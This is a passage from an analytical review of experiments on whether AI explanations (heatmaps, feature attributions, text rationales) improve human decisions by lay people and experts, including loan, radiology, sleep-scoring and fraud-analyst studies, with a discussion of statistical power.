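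In a second experiment, 76 other workers also saw LIME highlights. Pressure no longer clearly increased switching to right answers, and workers again gave up more right answers on the 10-cent reviews than under flat pay. Accuracy stayed at 49%. Haduong and Smith suspect that the highlights were too persuasive, even though one highlight marked the word "is" as a sign that a review was genuine. However, they tested highlights and no highlights in separate experiments, and their regressions found no clear effect of the highlights.

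Haduong and Smith reached a different conclusion in a 2025 revision. They compared a bonus, a penalty and a time limit, and combined these with no explanation, LIME highlights or a short rationale from ChatGPT. The results were mixed, and they replaced their claim of a general improvement with the claim that combinations sometimes help and sometimes harm. The prompt told ChatGPT which verdict to defend, so its rationales were arguments for an answer, not accounts of how the classifier reached it.

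In the revised regressions, pressure and explanations both have statistically significant negative coefficients for accuracy (−0.016 and −0.036) and for keeping a right answer when the AI's advice is wrong (−0.043 and −0.069). These results point the opposite way from the original subtitle, but they are hard to interpret. Each variable covered several conditions but has only one coefficient, so its sign may depend on how Haduong and Smith numbered the conditions. In the same tables, greater trust in the AI is associated with less switching to its right answers, which is odd enough to suggest a problem with how the variables were coded. Together, the two versions don't reliably show whether pressure makes explanations more useful.

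### Choosing not to see the explanation

In the studies so far, the experimenter decided who saw an explanation. At work, employees may have to click a button to get one, and what they stand to gain may affect whether they do. Chan tested this with online participants, who numbered 2,512 according to *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026). They acted as loan officers for a private American lender and reviewed requests for $10,000 each from two unemployed people. The AI put one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and approve both loans.

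The loans were real, and according to Chan's registration of the study, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), the lender would act on a participant's answer if a random draw selected it. The registration limited the analysis to people who had understood this. Half of the participants were due a fixed bonus, and the other half a bonus that depended on repayment. The amounts were $0.50 and $1.00, according to *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary on the research site Altiorem.

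In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the prediction. They were also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, according to Altiorem, and the gap was about 10 points when the instructions drew attention to fairness.

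Chan attributes this to wilful ignorance. An explanation might reveal that the AI had penalised a borrower for race or sex, which would force the participant to choose between a fair decision and a dollar. Participants who didn't know could take the dollar with a clear conscience. The experiment supports this reading, because the difference between the two groups shrank when the instructions presented the explanation as purely financial, or when an odd or even phone number replaced the borrowers' race and gender. The effect "disappeared" in these conditions according to a November 2025 abstract quoted in *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026), but only "faded" according to the 2026 abstract.

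When the explanations showed that race and gender had raised the predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. This was an increase of about 40%, which implies a rise from roughly 18% to 26%. Most experiments can't detect this way of acting on an explanation. The people who overrode the AI didn't necessarily think its prediction was wrong, and a study that scored decisions by repayment would count many of their overrides as mistakes.

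Altiorem's summary of the experiment, that higher stakes increase demand for predictions and reduce demand for transparency, is too broad. The finding holds for lay people who profit from a prediction and suspect that its explanation will make them uncomfortable. The larger bonus differed from the smaller one in what it depended on as well as in size. It depended on repayment, which put profit in conflict with fairness. If a bank instead paid Jonas for treating applicants equally, the same reasoning suggests that he would want the explanation more.

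People may undervalue explanations even without such a conflict. In Chan's second experiment, an AI had rated a borrower as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to find out whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those two years studying full time for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, since a high rating based on the gap would now deserve less weight. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%, whereas it rose by 23.7% when a short tutorial took them through the reasoning.

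Jonas could make the same mistake. Suppose he knows that Maria changed jobs fourteen months ago only because her previous employer closed. That fact helps him judge the 38% estimate only if he also knows that her short time in the job added 6 points to it. But he might feel that he already understands her situation and skip the explanation when it would help him most.

### From a bonus to a hospital or a court

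These experiments suggest that small amounts of money can change how often lay people follow an AI and whether they look at its explanation, though not always for the better. The participants were anonymous, bore no liability, and had no patient, manager or appeal court to answer to, so the experiments don't show that high stakes will make doctors and judges read explanations carefully. Johnson's results also don't show that serious cases make doctors more gullible.

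Liability could make people more or less careful with AI explanations. A doctor who might have to defend a diagnosis in court has a reason to check the AI's explanation. But if following an approved system is easier to defend than overriding it, the doctor also has a reason to accept advice that looks doubtful. Haduong and Smith cite a survey in which a sense of responsibility led managers to choose less sensibly between human and algorithmic advice, though it recorded only what the managers said they would do.

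Chan's participants could also punish others by cutting their bonuses, at a small cost to themselves. On average, they took 13.3% of earnings from people who had profited by accepting a biased recommendation. Penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender played a part. So people may be less inclined to stay ignorant on purpose when others can see them doing it. If a bank recorded which explanations its loan officers opened, Jonas would probably open more of them, but the bank couldn't tell from the record whether he had read them.

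The formula from Holstein and colleagues also gives a reason for caution about real work. Its *γ* and *β* represent how much the decision matters to the person making it, and a doctor's salary may stay the same even when a patient's life is at stake. Conscience and reputation can make the patient's outcome matter to the doctor, but no experiment here measured them. Holstein and colleagues also point out that heavy caseloads and time pressure keep *λ*, the term for effort, high in medicine and law, so the ratio *λ*/(*γ* + *β*) may be no smaller in a hospital than in an online study.

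In a hospital or a court, the two kinds of mistake also rarely do equal harm. Suppose missing a cancer does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary biopsy. A doctor should then order the biopsy whenever the risk of cancer is above 1/(1 + 20), or about 5%. If the AI classifies a patient as healthy but the doctor still sees a 10% risk, the doctor should override it, even though nine out of ten such biopsies will find no cancer. Johnson, Haduong and Smith, and Holstein and colleagues all counted every wrong answer equally, so in their experiments this doctor would appear to keep rejecting good advice.

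## Do experts use explanations as lay people do?

Expertise could make an explanation more useful, because an expert can check it, or less useful, because an expert may already know the answer. Most participants in experiments so far had no expertise in the subject. In a smaller number of studies, practitioners did their own kind of work with AI help, and the results give some support to both ideas.

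### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

The strongest of the earlier positive results comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers with an average of 13.8 years' experience looked for defects in 200 pictures of electronic products. Each picture came with an image of a faultless product for comparison and an AI's quality score from 0 to 100. Some workers also saw a heatmap of where the AI suspected a fault. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists with an average of 13.5 years' experience looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with either the AI's score alone or the score and a heatmap.

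Only 14% of the pictures in each experiment showed a defect or lesion, so someone who approved everything would have been right 86% of the time. Senoner and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of abnormal and normal pictures that people classified correctly, so that approving everything would score 50%.

| Measure | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heatmap |
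|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Agreement with correct advice | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Error recovery | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy for both factory workers and radiologists, and neither took longer per picture. If the groups with and without heatmaps were about equal in size, the regression results imply standardised effect sizes of roughly 1.0 for the factory workers and 0.5 for the radiologists. Haag's average effect size for adding an explanation was 0.09.

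Nearly all of the gain came from accepting good advice. Judging by its accuracy, the AI was wrong about only five of the 200 products and five of the 50 X-rays. With heatmaps, the average factory worker correctly overruled the AI on about half a picture more and accepted its correct advice on about ten more. The average radiologist made about four more right decisions by agreeing with correct advice and lost about a third of a decision by missing the AI's mistakes. That loss is too small to show that heatmaps made radiologists more likely to accept wrong advice, but it doesn't support the researchers' prediction that experts would overrule more of it.

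The radiologists found the same share of lesions with and without heatmaps, far more than the 71.4% the AI found on its own. But they raised fewer false alarms with heatmaps. Judging from the figures, they reported a lesion in about 32% of the clear X-rays without heatmaps and 23% with them. If they had accepted every AI answer, 90% of their decisions would have been right instead of 79%, but they would have missed two of the seven lesions. Senoner and colleagues say the radiologists were cautious because missing a lesion does more harm than ordering an unnecessary scan.

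Senoner and colleagues also repeated the factory task with online workers who weren't experts. Heatmaps raised the online workers' balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers, and the share of defects they found by 11.3 points, compared with 11.0. They describe the online workers' gain in balanced accuracy as slightly smaller than the experts'. But based on the standard errors, the 95% interval for that 1.4-point difference runs from about −4 to 7 points, so the experts may have benefited no more than the lay people did.

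The task may explain why. Someone who sees only a low score has to search the whole circuit board for the fault, while a heatmap shows where to look. Comparing that spot with a faultless board is then quick and takes little training. The heatmap, like the highlighted paths in the maze experiments, saved people a long search for something they could easily confirm.

Explanations have helped other experts less. Senoner and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues on diagnosing hospital patients, in which explanations raised accuracy by only 1.5 points over AI advice alone. They suspect that participants trusted the AI less because the study also included a deliberately biased version of it.

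### When an explanation misleads a doctor

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) found no overall gain from explanations. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with suggested findings, such as pneumonia, from an AI that was right 70% of the time. A quarter of the suggestions came with no explanation, a quarter with a heatmap, a quarter with a short text and a quarter with both. A model trained on real radiology reports generated the texts.

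Three experienced radiologists had decided beforehand whether the AI was right about each X-ray. They had also rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. The two judgments can differ, since an explanation might accurately describe a shadow at the base of a lung but name the wrong disease as its cause. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median rating, which gave four kinds of case, with the AI either right or wrong and its explanation rated either high or low.

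| AI's suggestion | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Revealing: it gives a reason to doubt the AI | Misleading: it lends support to a mistake |
| Right | Confusing: it casts doubt on good advice | Convincing: it supports good advice |

Across all cases, participants were about equally accurate with and without explanations. When the AI was wrong, however, their accuracy with text alone was 6.2 points lower than with a heatmap alone and 7.3 points lower than with both. In the misleading cases, text made them 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than if they had no explanation. Text also made them more willing to agree when the AI was right but the text was poor, and in those cases it raised their accuracy by 6.6 points compared with heatmaps. So text seems to have encouraged agreement whether or not its content was sound.

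Participants' decisions depended more on the quality of the heatmaps. Across the misleading and confusing cases, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. Across the revealing and convincing cases, a heatmap and text together raised it by 4.3 or 6.3 points (the paper reports both figures). Some of these results are no longer significant after correction for multiple tests, but the benefit of combined explanations in the revealing and convincing cases remains significant.

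These doctors seem to have checked the explanations, at least the visual ones. When they rightly rejected the AI's suggestion, they rated the heatmap as more useful the worse it was, presumably because a highlight in the wrong place revealed the mistake. They also spent longer on each X-ray when given a text explanation, an average of 42.8 seconds compared with 36.0 without any explanation, so the texts' effect wasn't simply due to doctors ignoring them. But checking an explanation could also mislead a doctor. One who confirms that the highlighted shadow is really there has verified the explanation but not the diagnosis, and may feel that the two are the same.

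Participants liked text best, with an average rank of 1.85 out of four. They ranked heatmaps last, slightly below no explanation. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was about 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the researchers had made both equally accurate. But participants accepted the AI's mistakes most often with text, the version a hospital would have chosen if it followed its doctors' preferences.

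Expertise alone doesn't easily explain why these results differ from Senoner's. The doctors Kayser and colleagues tested were less specialised than the radiologists, so they might have had more to gain from a heatmap, but overall they gained nothing. Heatmaps were also less suited to their task, because highlighting an area can show where a lesion is but not whether a cloudy area is pneumonia or fluid from heart failure. Even for lesions, though, the evidence is mixed. Kayser and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tang and colleagues in which maps of suspected lung nodules on chest X-rays did not improve performance.

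### Eight sleep scorers

Experts' final decisions show only part of how they use an explanation. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, recorded what eight professional sleep scorers changed. All had at least four years' experience, and more than half had over ten. Sleep scorers go through a night's recording of brain activity, breathing, pulse and movement and mark arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep. Doctors use the number of arousals per hour to diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea.

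Each scorer marked recordings of about three hours of sleep from each of four patients. For two patients, they marked the recording alone and then reviewed it with the AI's suggestions, once with explanations and once without. For the other two, they had the suggestions from the start, once with explanations and once without. The explanations included a feature attribution for each suggestion, a chart of which signals influenced the AI most overall, and a curve of its confidence over time.

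When the scorers reviewed their own work, they mostly added marks and rarely deleted any. Only one of the eight deleted anything without explanations, compared with half of them with explanations. They also generally added more marks when they had explanations. Explanations seem to have encouraged scorers to revise their work, a form of actionable use that measuring accuracy alone would miss.

Whether the additions were improvements depends on who decides what counts as an arousal. Kraft and colleagues used two standards. One was a consensus of the eight scorers' unaided marks and those of the clinic's original expert. The other was the clinic's own marks, which came from the same source as the AI's training data. The table gives the averages per scorer for the two recordings they first marked alone. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of marks that are correct, and recall *R*, the share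 of arousals found, as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

| Standard | Correct marks, alone | Correct marks, with AI | Wrong marks, alone | Wrong marks, with AI | F1, alone | F1, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' consensus | 51 | 64 | 56 | 90 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Clinic's marks | 58 | 88 | 50 | 66 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

The average scorer gained 13 correct marks and 34 wrong ones when judged against the consensus, and Kraft and colleagues conclude that the scorers couldn't reliably tell good suggestions from bad. The average scorer gained 30 correct marks and 16 wrong ones from the same review when judged against the clinic's standard. The AI moved the scorers towards the marking style it had learned, which is useful to a clinic that wants consistency but isn't evidence of better diagnosis. The scorers' unaided marks agreed only slightly better than chance, so they had no firm shared standard for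 checking suggestions.

The paper's main claim for explanations is that they improved scorers' performance by about 30% when scorers reviewed their own work. This figure is based on the ratio of each scorer's F1 to the AI's F1 on the same recording, using the clinic's standard. The average ratio was 0.90 with explanations and 0.69 without. But the AI itself did worse on the recording that came with explanations (0.66 against 0.75), which raises the ratio. The scorers' own F1 was 0.59 with explanations and 0.52 without, an increase of about 13%. When they had AI support from the start, their F1 was lower with explanations (0.54) than without (0.58), although the ratio was again higher with explanations.

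Adjusting for the AI's performance makes sense if some recordings are harder than others. But every scorer saw the same patient in a given condition, so the patient changed whenever the explanations did. The study therefore can't show how much of the 30% came from the explanations.

Explanations roughly doubled the median time scorers took, from 38 minutes to 66 when they reviewed their own work and from 18 to 36 when they had AI support from the start. The instructions required scorers to engage with the explanations, so these times don't show how long they would choose to spend on them. One scorer said evaluation went much faster with explanations. That was true when the AI helped from the start, but the same scorer took about twice as long with explanations in the review.

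The scorers differed widely in how much they relied on the AI. One accepted most of its suggestions during the reviews, which added 19 correct marks and 80 wrong ones, judged against the consensus. In the final session, which had no explanations, this scorer looked only at the places the AI had flagged and finished in five minutes. The resulting arousal count was the most accurate of any scorer's in that condition, because the AI happened to do well on that recording. Professional experience doesn't rule out the kind of reliance that researchers often attribute to crowd workers.

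All eight scorers called the explanations completely understandable, and they rated their trust in the AI with explanations at 8.8 out of 10, above their confidence in their own manual scoring (8.4). Yet the chart of important signals gave them a reason to doubt the AI, because it ranked breathing and pulse highest, whereas professional guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain signal. One scorer suggested that the AI should give more weight to brain activity, and another noticed that the AI's data differed greatly from what a human scorer normally looks at. The group's high trust suggests that this discrepancy didn't worry them much.

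### What clinicians did with a risk curve

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes AICare, a system that gave clinicians more freedom to explore. It shows how a patient's predicted risk has changed from visit to visit and lists the factors behind it. Clinicians can click on a factor to add its history to the risk curve. A language model writes a summary, and another screen compares the patient with others.

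The 16 participants included doctors, two nurses, two medical students and an intern. Thirteen worked in nephrology and judged how likely dialysis patients were to die within a year. The other three were obstetricians, who judged the risk of premature birth. Each assessed five real, anonymised patients with AICare and five with a plain summary of the patient's records. Because this compares AI with explanations to no AI, any benefit could come from the prediction alone.

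Zhu and colleagues class nine of the 12 participants in the screen recordings as senior and three as junior. The seniors hovered over points on the risk curve more often than the juniors (an average of 2.13 times against 0.60, apparently per patient). They also paged through the list of factors more (2.04 against 0.93) and moved more between the patient's history and current state (1.69 against 0.40). Zhu and colleagues conclude that experts test the AI's reasoning, while juniors use it as a framework for their own analysis.

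The recordings don't show that experience made the difference. The paper defines juniors as having at most five years' experience, but the three recorded juniors all came from a hospital where only one participant fits that definition. The other two were probably the nurses, who each had 11 to 15 years' experience. If so, the comparison is largely between doctors and nurses, whose jobs may give them different reasons to study a risk curve. Users also hover to read the values on the curve, so hovering could reflect curiosity as easily as doubt.

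The interviews give better evidence of checking, because the doctors raised objections that a crowd worker could hardly have made. A senior doctor distrusted the system when it gave cystatin C, a blood marker of kidney function, more weight than medical knowledge suggested. Another noticed that the written summary listed digestive disease as a concern although the patient's record showed none. A third, who usually watched albumin and potassium, saw that the AI stressed sodium and a hormone, and said such a difference would lead her to consult the literature. The doctors in Mansi and colleagues' interviews similarly asked for a way to compare the AI with sources they already trusted.

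It isn't clear that the checking improved decisions. Zhu and colleagues analysed accuracy only for the eight participants at one nephrology department, who were right in 72.5% of cases with AICare and 62.5% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. With AICare, the five seniors' right answers rose from 14 to 20 out of 25, while the three juniors' fell from 11 to 9 out of 15. Across all 16 participants, confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5 and reported workload fell. The students in Cohen and colleagues' study also became more confident after an explanation, but not more accurate.

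### Fourteen stated preferences

Clinicians' opinions are much easier to collect than their decisions, and those opinions can be mistaken for evidence of use. In *Bridging the Trust Gap*, Yesmin, Shirmin and Bristy (2026) surveyed 14 clinicians in Bangladesh, all with less than five years' experience, about an AI that predicts health risks in pregnancy. For each of three invented or sample cases, the clinicians saw a bare risk score, a SHAP feature attribution, and a hybrid display that combined SHAP with medical rules and the patient's measurements. They chose the hybrid in 30 of 42 answers (71.4%), and said they would trust the explanations in practice in 54.8% of answers.

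The clinicians made no decisions about patients in the survey, so it can't show whether the hybrid would have changed any. They might have preferred the hybrid because it included the measurements, which they would want to see with or without an AI. Their average ratings for clarity were only about 3 out of 5. They also pointed out that the system lacked basic information, such as how far along the pregnancy was. That was probably their most useful response, because a doctor without that information would struggle to check the AI's answer, however good the explanation was.

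The survey also didn't test whether clinicians would question an explanation. According to SHAP, the model's most important factor was access to healthcare, which the researchers had added themselves as a synthetic score for each region of the country. A test of how clinicians use explanations could have measured whether they noticed that a patient's region counted for more than her blood pressure, and whether they then gave the prediction less weight. Clinicians' preference for a display doesn't show whether they would spot such a problem.

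### Checking an explanation or not needing one

Gaube and colleagues (2023) addressed experience more directly in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. According to Kraft and colleagues, clinicians with less experience benefited most from explanations, and experienced experts did not benefit significantly. Senoner and colleagues note that the explanations were annotations made by human experts rather than by an explanation method. The study therefore shows what doctors can do with a good explanation, which may be more than they can do with a typical heatmap. The benefit in the title also comes from correct advice, so it doesn't show that explanations help inexperienced doctors catch an AI's mistakes.

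This fits the idea that experts don't need explanations. A specialist who recognises pneumonia immediately gains nothing from a marker that points to it. In the cost-benefit account behind the maze experiments, solving the case alone takes such a person so little effort that checking the AI's reasoning isn't worthwhile. The radiologists' rate of finding lesions stayed constant, which also fits, since they found nine out of ten without any heatmap.

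The rival idea is that experts benefit more because only they can verify an explanation. The nephrologist who objected to cystatin C did this, as did the doctors who recognized bad heatmaps in Kayser and colleagues' experiment. But if verification were the main benefit, explanations should mainly improve experts' error recovery. The factory workers' error recovery did improve, but this contributed little to their overall gain. The radiologists' error recovery did not improve, and the sleep scorers accepted many suggestions that their own consensus rejected.

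Neither idea explains the factory results well. Workers with nearly 14 years' experience gained a lot from heatmaps, which they shouldn't have if experts don't need them. Lay people gained about as much, and that is hard to explain if only experts can verify heatmaps. Years in a job are a poor measure of how much help someone needs with a particular task. Despite their experience, the factory workers missed 18% of the defects when they had the score alone, at about five seconds per picture, so they had plenty of room to improve.

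The two ideas are also compatible. Suppose a novice gets 40% of cases wrong and explanations help correct 10% of those errors, a gain of 4 percentage points. A specialist who gets 5% wrong and can correct 80% of those errors with explanations also gains 4 points. A general doctor who gets 25% wrong and can correct 40% of them gains 10. These numbers are invented, but they show how explanations could be most useful to people with intermediate expertise, who know enough to check an answer but still need help.

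Kayser and colleagues recruited doctors who weren't radiologists for roughly this reason. They were looking for people who could judge the AI but would still want its advice. The doctors' results show that an explanation can also lead people to abandon right answers, which the simple calculation leaves out. For these doctors, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

### Expert and lay results side by side

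The direction of the effect varies about as much among experts as among lay people. Heatmaps helped factory workers and radiologists, three kinds of explanation made no overall difference to the doctors in Kayser and colleagues' experiment, and the sleep scorers' results depend on the recording and the standard. These results don't suggest that explanations generally help one group where they don't help the other.

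The effects in Senoner and colleagues' experiments are much larger than Haag's average, which covers mostly different tasks. The task and the heatmap are more likely causes of the difference than expertise, because the online workers' gain on the factory task was nearly as large as the experts'. There is no lay result to compare with the radiologists' gain, and a meaningful one would be hard to get, because people who can't read an X-ray would be doing a different task.

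Experts and lay people are most alike in how explanations influence them. In both groups, fluent text can increase agreement with wrong advice, confidence can rise without accuracy, and the explanations people like best aren't reliably the ones that help them most. But experts also have knowledge that the explanation doesn't contain, which lets them object to a factor, notice a contradiction or look something up. It also makes them treat some mistakes as worse than others, as the radiologists did when they tolerated false alarms to avoid missing lesions. Experiments in which students solve puzzles can't show this behaviour.

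Only the factory task gave experts and lay people the same cases, so most comparisons between the two groups also involve different tasks, AIs and explanations. The experts in these studies saw heatmaps, feature attributions, rules and written text, but no counterfactual explanations or similar past cases. Kraft and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists did better with explanations of features in the X-ray they were reading than with typical examples. Lay mushroom pickers did best with similar photographs, but the mushroom and X-ray tasks differ in too many ways for this contrast to show an effect of expertise.

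The stakes were also lower than in the participants' usual work. The factory workers judged stored pictures, and the clinicians judged old records or X-rays, so their answers affected no products or patients.

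## Why experts are hard to study and what is used instead

Most studies of experts are too small to detect the effects that explanations usually have. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from a working medical AI system. Participants in 75 of them had medical training. The average study had 34.5 participants, and 21 of the 41 purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer. The researchers acknowledged the small sample as a limitation in only six of those 21. The review lists 29 studies that measured trust, 23 that measured task performance and only two that measured reliance.

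### What a small study can detect

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment detects an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect. With two groups of equal size and a standardised effect size *d*, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 15.7 / *d*²

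where 1.96 comes from the 5% false alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% power. Haag's average gain of 0.52 over no help needs about 58 people per group. His average gain of 0.09 from adding an explanation to AI advice needs about 1,940. A hospital study can therefore be large enough to show that an AI helps doctors and still be far too small to show whether its explanations do.

A study needs fewer participants if each person works both with and without explanations, because each person serves as their own comparison. The smallest effect that a study of *n* people can reliably detect is then 2.8/√*n*.

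| Design | People in total | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 3,880 | 0.09 |
| Two groups | 116 | 0.52 |
| Two groups | 16 | 1.40 |
| Everyone sees both conditions | 85 | 0.30 |
| Everyone sees both conditions | 16 | 0.70 |

These figures use a normal approximation, which is slightly optimistic for the smallest groups. The last two rows give effects relative to the spread of people's individual changes, not the spread of their scores. If people's scores in the two conditions are strongly correlated (0.8), an effect of 0.70 relative to the spread of changes is only about 0.44 relative to the spread of scores. Testing each person in both conditions still takes about 970 people to detect an effect of 0.09, and experience in one condition can affect how people behave in the next.

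Low power also distorts positive results. Suppose the true effect is 0.09 and 16 doctors see both conditions. The study has only a 6 or 7% chance of a significant result, which requires a measured effect of at least 0.49 (1.96/√16) in either direction, more than five times the true size. About one in six significant results would point in the wrong direction. A large effect in a small study of experts is therefore weak evidence, especially if similar studies without a clear result went unpublished.

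### What experts object to

Experts' time is expensive, and they often can't interrupt their work for a researcher. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks while it built a chatbot that advises lecturers on teaching. The team needed experts for much the same purposes as researchers who test AI explanations, though it wasn't testing explanations itself.

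The developers first wanted to record real consultations between lecturers and the university's teaching consultants. They gave up because recording would have required consent and extra work, and might have changed what people were willing to say. Staged consultations with four volunteers produced too little material. The team then built a simulated lecturer. Eighteen paid experts typed advice to it at times they chose, producing more than 130 conversations.

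Even this flexible arrangement tired people. One expert worked for 15 to 20 minutes at a time, found the scenarios repetitive and picked the more interesting ones. Skipping routine cases would bias an experiment on explanations, because passive viewing may be most common in those cases. When the team asked experts to score the chatbot's answers, the work was so tedious that the developers took over most of it.

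In 90-minute workshops, experts helped write criteria that a second language model would use to score the chatbot. Several lost track of the task and kept evaluating the chatbot instead of the criteria. They asked for more time and for the material in advance. An experimenter who gave busy doctors a similarly unfamiliar task could mistake their confusion for a failure to use the explanations.

The experts had a deeper objection, which was that they worried about what would happen to their knowledge. "I'm giving it all my tips and tricks," said one consultant, who half suspected that the project was meant to replace them. The experts took part largely because they trusted colleagues at their own university, and would have been less comfortable helping a company.

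Recruiting through personal contacts is often the only practical way to find experts, but it narrows the sample. People who agree to take part may share an employer and training, be unusually curious about AI, or want a colleague's project to succeed. Szymanski and colleagues studied a single team, so they can't show how common these objections are among doctors or loan officers.

### Right answers and wrong advice

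Many expert tasks have no agreed right answer. The sleep scorers' results, for example, depended on whose marks counted as correct. If the reference answers are wrong at random in 20% of two-option cases, an explanation that raises people's true accuracy from 70% to 75% raises their measured accuracy only from 62% to 65%, because some right decisions count as wrong and some wrong ones count as right. Detecting a gain of three points instead of five takes nearly three times as many people. The problem is worse if the reference answers share the AI's mistakes, because people who follow those mistakes will be scored as correct.

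Error recovery is particularly hard to measure because researchers can't ethically give a doctor deliberately wrong advice about a patient in treatment. They could wait for the AI to make mistakes, but if it is right 95% of the time, a doctor would have to judge about 1,000 cases to see 50 errors. Most researchers use old cases instead, so that no patient is at risk, and often include more errors than the AI would normally make. But a participant who notices the extra errors has good reason to trust the AI less than a doctor using it at work would.

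### Three fraud analysts

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) used unusually realistic conditions. An online retailer uses a model to score purchases for fraud. It automatically approves purchases with low scores and rejects those with high scores, and analysts review most of the cases in between. The three participants were all the analysts the partner organisation had for this work. They reviewed real past transactions, about 15% of them fraudulent, and could approve, decline or escalate each one to a senior colleague.

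With only three analysts, the researchers couldn't compare groups, so they randomly assigned transactions to seven conditions, 500 to each. The analysts saw the transaction data alone, the data with the model's score, or the data with the score and a feature attribution. Three of the attributions came from real explainers. The other two were placebos, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

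The main measure was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. The researchers estimated that on a $100 purchase, letting a fraud through costs $300 and blocking an honest customer costs $80, including effects on future business. The times in the table include a ten-minute penalty for each escalation.

| Condition | Revenue lost | Seconds per transaction | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Escalated |
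|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Score added | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

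The score made the analysts faster and more accurate, though it didn't clearly reduce lost revenue. Adding an explanation improved none of the measures, and TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP) and TreeInterpreter clearly slowed the analysts down. The real explainers did no better than the placebos. Yet the analysts said they were sure of their decision in 36% of cases with LIME and 24% with the score alone, and they escalated about as many transactions as before.

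Most of the time saved depends on the ten-minute penalty for each escalation. Escalations fell by 3.7 percentage points when the score appeared, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. The analysts also worked through the conditions in a fixed order, with explanations last, so practice could explain why they were quicker with some later explanations. It doesn't easily explain why TreeSHAP slowed them down, since practice normally makes people faster.

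The explanations may have done harm even though there was no clear difference. The analysts caught about 39% of frauds with the three real explainers and 49% with the score alone. Each condition had only about 75 frauds, so the gap could be due to chance or to a real loss of attention.

An earlier experiment with the same three analysts had suggested the opposite. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) found that the analysts became less accurate when they saw the score and recovered much of the loss when they also saw explanations. In that experiment, half of the transactions were fraudulent, every mistake counted equally, and the analysts couldn't escalate. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed all three conditions at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered, or how much of the difference is due to chance. But a bank probably can't safely rely on a finding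 that didn't hold when the experiment was redesigned, even with the same analysts, explainers and kind of transaction.

### Many cases from a few experts

Five hundred transactions per condition give a fairly precise picture of three people. How well that picture fits other analysts depends on how much experts differ from each other. Suppose *K* experts each judge *m* cases with explanations and *m* without, and are right about 70% of the time. If the true benefit varies between experts with a standard deviation of *σ*, the standard error of the average benefit is approximately

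√[(*σ*² + 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / *m*) / *K*]

More cases shrink only the second term inside the brackets, while more experts shrink both. The table assumes that *σ* is 8 percentage points.

| Experts | Cases per expert in each condition | Total cases in each condition | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 150 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 500 | 1,500 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 4.6 |
| 30 | 50 | 1,500 | 2.2 |

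With only three experts, increasing the number of cases each one judges from 50 to 500 improves the estimate a good deal, but increasing it further to 5,000 adds almost nothing. Thirty experts judging 50 cases each give a far better estimate than three judging 500 each, even though both studies collect 1,500 decisions.

None of this matters if the question is only about those three people. The fraud analysts were everyone the organisation could have given the explanations to, so the experiment answered its practical question reasonably well. It is much weaker evidence about analysts elsewhere, and weaker still about Jonas.

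### Who and what can stand in for experts

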